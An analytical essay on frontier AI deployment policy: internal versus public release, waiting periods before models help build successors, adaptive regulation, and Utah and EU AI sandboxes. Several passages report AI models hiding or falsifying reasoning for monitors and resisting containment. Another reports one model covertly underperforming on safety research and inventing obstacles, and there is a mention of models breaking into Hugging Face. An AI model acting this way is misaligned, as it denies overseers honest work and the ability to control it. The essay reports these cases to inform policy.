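*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, describes the internal debates based on more than two dozen sources. It reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

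Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made the same point almost two years earlier, adding that a powerful model is a security risk even in storage because someone may steal it.

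The sources are anonymous and the tests they described are not public, so the article is better evidence of what employees believe than of what the models can do. If the employees are right, keeping the models for internal use is a strange response, because it protects the public from misuse but leaves the least controllable models in use where developers build new ones.

### What Anthropic delayed

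Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, and news organisations disagreed about what he had delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the "general release" of new advanced models.

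In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, so there was no finished model to hold back. He wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights (the trained parameters) and the quality of its alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

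The delay therefore doesn't restrict public release or internal use. Anthropic's staff can keep working with the unreleased models they already have and learning from them.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The transfer of 100 people to safety work may matter more than the delay. One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which nobody outside the company can rule out.

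### A wait before a model helps build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation. One part of it concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to make better AI models. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from using models to write code for filtering data, which companies have done for years, to each model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks the latter would be dangerous and may soon be possible.

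Amodei proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei says this wait could grow over time.

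Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day delay for each generation of models is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Even if all progress halted during each delay, the delays would add up to 84 days.

A waiting period would slow progress but not halt it, because researchers would carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result with a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project.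 They also find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. His estimates come from the same project's modelling, so the results are not independent.

Amodei's rule limits what a company may do with a new model in those weeks, but the wait by itself doesn't make anyone test the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards could use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already doing damage and the new one could counter it. The delay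 would postpone the evidence that comes from using the model for real work.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss longer delays, such as letting companies do AI research only with models that are some months old, or only with models below a set level of capability. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, but would ideally combine both approaches.

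All these rules have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and that distinction may be hard to enforce. Amodei's 14-day wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it doesn't restrict safety research. But when OpenAI found that its long-running model forgot instructions during a long session, it trained the model to remember them better, which made it both safer and more capable.

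### Patel's counterproposal

On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted the idea of a waiting period and proposed an amendment. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he argues that no model should help build its successor until it has been in public use for at least 90 days. Brinton had suggested a similar rule a week earlier. Patel's argument rests on four premises:

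1. Helping to build a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. An untrustworthy model could corrupt the successor's training data or weaken the systems meant to contain it, and the successor would be able to do more than the model people were already afraid of.
2. The problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with its successor. A model too dangerous for customers is therefore too dangerous for this research.
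3. Without a rule, the gap between internal and public models will grow. A release takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions, and it may provoke a political backlash if models begin to replace workers. The revenue from customers will meanwhile look small beside the prize for reaching superintelligence first.
4. Public use brings scrutiny. Developers would find more faults, governments and citizens would see what the models can do, and the leading company would find it harder to concentrate power in its own hands.

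Patel's rule would let companies take the time they need to build safeguards before releasing a model. The public version could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that. But under the rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos to develop new models until Fable was available to the public.

The first premise is plausible, at least for models that do much of the research themselves. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model that automates AI research shapes the aims of the models after it, so a company that doesn't check for dangerous aims until a later model's public release has waited too long. The danger is smaller when a model only filters data or speeds up calculations under close supervision. Current practice falls between these two cases.

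The growth of Anthropic's own use of Claude gives some support to the third premise. Existing law may also encourage companies to delay public release while using models internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on catastrophic risks before it releases a frontier model to the public. Liability for harm to outsiders also gives a company a reason to delay release but little reason to delay internal use. This is a problem for Thierer and others who would rely on lawsuits instead of advance rules.

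### What ninety quiet days would show

AdamYedidia, whom Patel otherwise persuaded, doubts with good reason that a period of public use without trouble is strong evidence that a model is safe to use for research on its successor.

Customers don't use a model for the same work as the company's own staff. They don't give it access to an AI company's training data and research code, so a model that would tamper with them has no chance to do so in public use. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, customers will never see the use that the rule is meant to make safe. Patel needs that refusal to keep the model from helping rivals, but it removes the most relevant evidence. If a model is deliberately waiting for an opportunity, as the argument about having no second attempt supposes, we would expect it to behave well during 90 days of public use.

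Some faults are also too subtle for customers to notice. OpenAI described one on 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when it was framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

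The drop was correlated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. But researchers who get quietly poor work instead of a refusal don't know to look elsewhere, and may conclude that a promising safety method has failed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

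GPT-6 Astra had been open to the public since September. Customers were unlikely to discover this fault because few of them do AI safety research, and a model that already fails on five hard items out of six can fail slightly more often without anyone suspecting that it is deliberate. A tester would need about 800 independent items under each description to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 16 to 10 percent at the usual significance level. OpenAI's staff could notice the fault because they used the model for safety research.

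Public release can still reveal that a model is unfit to build its successor. If a model often deceived customers or exceeded their instructions, 90 days with millions of users would probably expose it. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults of this kind. Patel's rule would therefore work better for rejecting bad models than for certifying good ones. To certify a model, a company would also need to watch it do the kind of research it would do on a successor, on a small scale and in isolation, much as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

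The rule would also have to cover what happens when something goes wrong. A company that wants to start using its model on day 91 has an incentive to release it too early and to look less closely for faults on day 60. Drug companies have a similar incentive, which is one reason regulators check their trials.

### Misuse and loss of control

Patel's second premise is only partly right. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging a data centre. That is a reasonable claim about monitors, but misuse and loss of control require different protections overall.

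To guard against misuse by users, a developer needs classifiers that block harmful requests, some knowledge of who its customers are and the ability to ban them. Loss of control is a danger from the model itself, so the developer needs secure isolation, limits on what the model can change and independent checks on its work. A model that obeys anyone could be disastrous in public but fairly safe if only fifty vetted engineers can use it. Internal use could still be risky with a model that refuses every criminal, because the model might spoil the company's research.

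Patel compares a company that keeps an untrustworthy model for internal research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. The comparison fits a model that may act against its developers, which is the kind that the employees who spoke to Axios were mostly describing. It doesn't fit a model that merely follows orders too readily, which is safe enough inside the company but not in public use. Patel's rule would delay research with both kinds, although his argument justifies the delay only for the first.

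Even if a company vets its engineers, a small group inside it could use a powerful model for its own ends. Public release helps counter this risk by giving other people comparable tools, which is part of Patel's fourth premise.

### Models for defenders only

Some models may be too dangerous for general release but useful for defence. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving Mythos models only to selected defenders, starting with Claude Mythos Preview, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws, so the benefit to defenders is uncertain.

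Patel's rule would allow such a programme. It would only bar the developer from using the model in research on its successors until a version was in public use, so the existence of models like Mythos is a weak objection to the rule.

The risk of misuse is a reason not to release everything at once. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back public models probably reduces misuse in the short term, because defenders get a head start. It treats the effect over the next one to five years as less certain, because wider release lets more people work on defence and avoids the sudden jump in public capabilities that can follow a long delay. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but a public model can refuse dangerous requests in biology with less harm to defenders' work.

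The essay tentatively suggests that a limited release such as Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one. That seems too pessimistic about repairing software, since one partner's fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. It is probably right about learning how people misuse a model or come to depend on it. Anthropic chose a few organisations to do defensive work, and their use of the model can't show how millions of customers or determined criminals would use it.

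### Who learns

A restriction on release may leave the amount of use unchanged and still change who can learn from it.

| Arrangement | Who gets the evidence | What they are poorly placed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | How outsiders would use or attack the model |
| Internal use with embedded evaluators | The developer and the evaluators | The same, though evaluators can check the developer's account |
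| Selected partners, as in Project Glasswing | The developer and its partners | Ordinary use, and misuse by people nobody would choose as partners |
| Required tests before internal use | The developer, and an auditor or regulator if they see the results | Faults that appear only in real work |
| Public release | The developer, users, outside researchers, rivals and attackers | How the model behaves in research on its successor |

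Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed them in September, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. He now wants the law to require them at every frontier company, so that someone independent can judge whether safeguards are adequate and work as described. They could also settle factual questions that people without that access can only speculate about, such as what Anthropic would have done in December without the delay.

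METR's review of Anthropic is an example of what such access can produce. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. ABC News reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Customers could not have worked this out from using Claude. Because METR published its findings, Brinton could also estimate the gap between internal and public models. If evaluators had to keep such results secret, the company would learn more, but everyone else would still know almost nothing.

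Evaluators with full access still cannot stop a dangerous project unless someone gives them that power. Amodei therefore proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that they publicly disclose serious incidents. Under this proposal, the government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because no one can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather have a government make those judgements than a company assessing the dangers of its own work.

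## Rules that limit use and still produce evidence

A regulator can allow some use of an AI system, collect evidence from it, and then raise or lower the limit, much as adaptive licensing would do for medicines. Economists have worked out what such a rule might look like, and Utah and the European Union have begun to use versions of it. How much anyone learns depends on what the rule limits, what evidence the permitted use produces, who sees that evidence, and what makes the limit change.

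### A trial first, then release or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first compares a new AI system's value to its users with the harm it expects the system to do to everyone. If the value is greater, the developer may sell to everyone immediately. If not, the developer may sell only to a limited number of people. After this trial, the regulator repeats the comparison and either opens the system to everyone or orders its withdrawal.

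Making developers pay for the harm they cause is the obvious alternative, but it works badly when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Suppose a system at full use is worth 10 per period to its users, and the developer collects all of that in fees. If the system is harmful, it also does 100 in damage per period to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the system is harmful, while the developer sincerely thinks the chance is 5 percent.

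A tax on actual damage works like liability. The developer expects to earn 10 and pay 0.05 × 100 = 5 in tax, so it releases the system to everyone, even though the regulator expects damage of 40. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a tax would lead to the right decisions if both sides held the same beliefs. Even then, a company earning 10 might be unable to pay damages of 100.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for expected damage, using its own estimate. Full use would cost the developer 40, so it would not release to everyone. It might still pay for a trial, hoping that good results would end the charge. Suppose the chance that a trial gives a clear answer is the square root of the share of people in it, *x*, so a trial on 1 percent of people has a 10 percent chance. The trial loses 40 − 10 = 30 per unit of use, and a good result allows a full release worth 10 in the next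 period. The regulator thinks the system has a 60 percent chance of being harmless, so it values the trial at 6√*x* − 30*x*, which is highest when *x* is 1 percent. The developer is 95 percent sure the system is harmless, so it values the trial at 9.5√*x* − 30*x* and prefers to include about 2.5 percent of people.

To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, but then any developer could pay less by pretending to be worried. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes.

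The regulator estimates that the capped trial is worth 0.3, the trial under the advance tax 0.2, and the release under liability −24. So nearly all the benefit in this example comes from acting before the release, and the choice between a tax and a cap matters little.

These figures are calculated from the regulator's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues treat as correct. If the developer's beliefs were correct instead, an immediate full release would be worth 14.5 and the capped trial only 1. The rule makes the regulator's judgment of the risk final, which helps only if regulators judge risks better than developers do.

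Like Gans's model, this one assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. It also assumes that the first few users provide a lot of information, so at least a tiny trial of a reversible system is always optimal, even if the system could help a single user start a pandemic. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator approve or refuse without a trial. This seems too blunt, because they reach it by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless. In the earlier example of a release that nobody could withdraw, a revealing trial on 10 percent of people was still worth 6.5.

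### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A single trial followed by one decision suits harms that appear quickly, but other harms appear only as use spreads or as years pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use, which Gans studied, with learning over time, which Acemoglu and Lensman studied.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a ceiling on the scale the company may reach with the technology. The company pays nothing below the ceiling and may not exceed it. A regulator might let an AI companion have 10,000 users in its first month and 100,000 in its second if no serious harm appeared, and then hold it there until results from a study of dependence were available a year later. The first increase would depend on evidence from use, and the next on evidence that takes time to gather.

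In the model, the company cares less about harm than the public does, or gains more from success. It may also know things the regulator doesn't. Each ceiling is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence.

The first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case for the public than the speed limit, where a rule's worst case is the least favourable combination of company motives and private knowledge under that rule. A company with no private knowledge can be expected to expand as fast as the limit allows, which gives the public the same result as if the regulator had been in charge. If a company eager to expand goes more slowly than that, it probably has a reason to wait, and the public gains from the delay too.

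The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. Some complicated taxes offer the same guarantee as the adaptive speed limit, but a regulator using one would at some point find a replacement that was never worse for the public and sometimes better. A company that foresaw the change could exploit it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive speed limit offers the guarantee without this weakness.

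Neither theorem determines how high the ceilings should be. To calculate them, the regulator needs a probability of harm and an estimate of the damage, and people dispute both for AI. The rule with the best worst-case outcome also may not have the best average outcome. The model assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs about the risk, so it leaves out the honest disagreement that Guerreiro and colleagues emphasise. It also has only one company, so no foreign rival can overtake that company while it waits.

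The regulator's evidence matters most in practice, because the ceiling can keep rising if a company finds a danger and doesn't report it. Embedded evaluators and incident reports would help the regulator set better ceilings, but the model takes the regulator's access to evidence as given. The model also treats all scaling as irreversible, but for a hosted AI system, a regulator would want the power to lower the ceiling as well as to stop raising it.

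Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace gives people time to build safeguards. Their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe while people wait, as long as harm is no easier to fix at a larger scale.

### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where a company can try a product under relaxed rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy works with an industry's regulator to temporarily adjust a rule for one AI product, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office then recommends changes to state law based on what it learns.

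One of these agreements lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It cannot prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, reports Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Supervision loosens in three stages:

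1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a sample of prescriptions each week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for sharing data with the state and with auditors the state has vetted. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's output, and the agreement states that the waiver is not an endorsement.

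If the first 500 patients pass without a serious error, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of 3/500, or 0.6 percent. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients; if these are in addition to the first 100, the bound is 0.5 percent.) Either result would rule out a system that regularly makes dangerous mistakes, but would be weak evidence about rare ones. A rate of 0.6 percent would mean 600 serious errors among 100,000 patients. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no errors in the first 500.

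For skin creams, this may be enough evidence to continue, because most mistakes will be minor and a patient can stop the treatment. But the bound covers only errors that the reviewing doctor notices. A doctor who looks at the same photographs as the system may miss the same thing, and a bad reaction may come weeks after the review. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the rest were dangerous mistakes or differences of taste.

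An older pilot has already produced some results. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions in Utah for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the count of 250 restarts for each class of drug, and doctors later check a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting by class makes sense because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about how well the AI renews antidepressants.

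TechTarget reports that the state released results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In 97 percent, either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, which could only raise this figure, so it is probably too high. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

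The American College of Physicians says a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A reviewer who reads the system's notes and agrees with the renewal cannot tell what a conversation with the patient would have revealed. To measure that loss, the state would have to compare the pilot's patients with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way.

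Doctors on the state's advisory board, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), also objected. The board complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. State officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. Doctronic must also report every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

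Utah's design is fairly close to an adaptive speed limit, since supervision loosens as evidence comes in and the state can stop the process. Whether a state may do this at all is a separate question. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive only state rules, and she asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests in Europe

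Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union's AI Act as close to the rule they recommend, because it provides for testing before full deployment. The Act matches that rule only partly, because joining one of its regulatory sandboxes is voluntary, so a regulator cannot use one to require a trial of a doubtful product.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing much of the Act's timetable. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authorities, who can stop the work if they find a serious risk that cannot be reduced. The authorities do not fine a company that follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but it stays liable for damage to others. At the end, the authorities write a report on what they learned, which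 becomes public only if both they and the company agree.

The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the authorities and normally needs the participants' informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. These conditions suit a hiring tool, because an employer can reconsider its rejections, but a test of at most a year would miss a harm that takes two years to appear.

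Early results are mostly about compliance. Spain started ahead of the deadline, chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in 2025, and used the experience to write guides to the Act. The guides help companies follow the rules but do not measure how often such systems harm people.

Sandboxes have a longer record in finance. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted them since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. One of the better-known evaluations, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that British firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox. However, the amount of capital firms raise is a poor measure of how much a regulator learned about risk.

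### Reports of serious incidents

A duty to report incidents doesn't restrict use, but it is meant to help regulators learn when a restriction is needed. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone may have died because of the system, and two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

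Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California can therefore receive some evidence about models that have not been released to the public.

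What the state learns depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so whether the law covered the break-in would depend on details like these. A narrow definition keeps out trivial reports, but also many near misses of the kind that engineers in other industries learn from.

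Regulators also can't tell from incident reports how common a failure is unless they know how much people used each model. The California reports are confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary due from 2027, so outside researchers will find it hard to work out such rates. SB 53 doesn't let the state order a model's withdrawal, so officials who learned of a danger could still need a new law, or the company's cooperation, to do anything about it.

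### Expiry and review clauses

An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, while a review clause only requires somebody to look at the rule again. Expiry better answers Thierer's complaint that old rules persist, but its effect on learning depends on whether the expiring rule restricts or permits use.

If a restriction expires, the product becomes legal by default, so a developer that expects unfavorable evidence can stall until then. If a permission expires, as Utah's do after 12 months, the company has to persuade the state to renew it, and missing evidence counts against the company. The American chemical law of 1976 and the European one of 2007 also differed over who bears the burden of proof. For AI, a sensible combination would be a restriction that expires unless the regulator has begun the studies that justify it, and a permission that expires unless the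 developer has finished the studies it promised.

Legislatures can also postpone an expiry date. Utah's law on disclosing the use of generative AI was due to lapse in May 2025, but the legislature moved the date to July 2027. That may have been the right decision, but a legislature can extend a law without having learned anything new.

Review clauses are easier to satisfy. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and SB 53 requires yearly advice on which models and developers the law should cover. Kolt and colleagues criticized the AI Act for not specifying what evidence should lead to a change. A clause could state, for example, that a use leaves the high-risk list after a certain number of supervised decisions with an error rate below a given level.

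| Design | What it limits | Evidence it yields | Who sees the evidence | What changes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rule | Number of people in the trial | Harm during the trial | Developer and regulator | One decision after the trial |
| Adaptive speed limit | Scale allowed in each period | Effects of growing use, and research that takes time | The company, and the regulator in part | New evidence in each period |
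| Utah's prescribing pilots | Products, treatments and unsupervised decisions | Doctors' reviews of prescriptions | The company, the state and vetted auditors | The state's judgement of each phase; expiry after 12 months |
| Real-world test under the AI Act | Length of the test and who takes part | Performance on consenting participants | Developer and national authorities | The end of the test |
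| Incident reporting | Nothing directly | Serious failures | Regulators, with summaries for the public | A separate decision, if the regulator has the power |

### How such schemes fail

A trial can be large enough overall but include too few of the people most at risk. Suppose 25 of the first 500 patients in an acne pilot have dark skin, and the system makes a serious error with one such patient in 50. The chance that none of the 25 is affected is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. This risk is plausible because AI systems that read photographs of skin have often done worse on dark skin, which is rarer in their training data. To reduce it, the state could keep reviewing every prescription for a group until enough of its members had taken part, as the refill pilot reportedly does for each class of drug.

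People who volunteer for a trial also differ from those who would use the product later. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a trial before wider release, but its participants were hand-picked defenders, so it could reveal little about misuse. Similarly, a company with something to hide is unlikely to apply to a voluntary sandbox.

Follow-up often lapses once a product is on sale, as it did with many drugs that received accelerated approval. This is less of a risk in Utah's pilots because the permission ends on a fixed date. But random sampling produces evidence slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, 10,000 unsupervised renewals will include about ten, and a 10 percent sample will catch about one. The state would learn more from the same number of reviews if doctors checked some renewals at random but concentrated on patients with several illnesses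 or recent changes in treatment.

Limits can also remain unchanged because nobody is required to revise them. Officials who loosen a rule may be blamed for the next injury, while few people notice the benefits that patients missed under the stricter rule. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase five months into a 12-month agreement. Caution was reasonable given how little data there was, but the state cannot learn what happens without a doctor's approval while doctors approve every renewal. A rule could set a date by which the regulator must widen the limit, tighten it or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

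The opposite danger is that a company needs the limit raised before the evidence justifies it. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which cannot pay for much of a doctor's time, so its business probably depends on reaching the phase in which doctors check only a sample. The state also has mixed motives, because its AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, though officials told the medical board that they have no stake in whether any company succeeds. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026 despite the controversy over its programme. One of them lets another company's AI authorise refills, although Doctronic's trial had not finished.

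Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem assumes a regulator who wants only what is best for the public, so it doesn't show that a speed limit would withstand this pressure. A regulator could make the pressure easier to resist by publishing the error rate that would stop the pilot, and the number of patients needed to measure it, before the first patient signs up.
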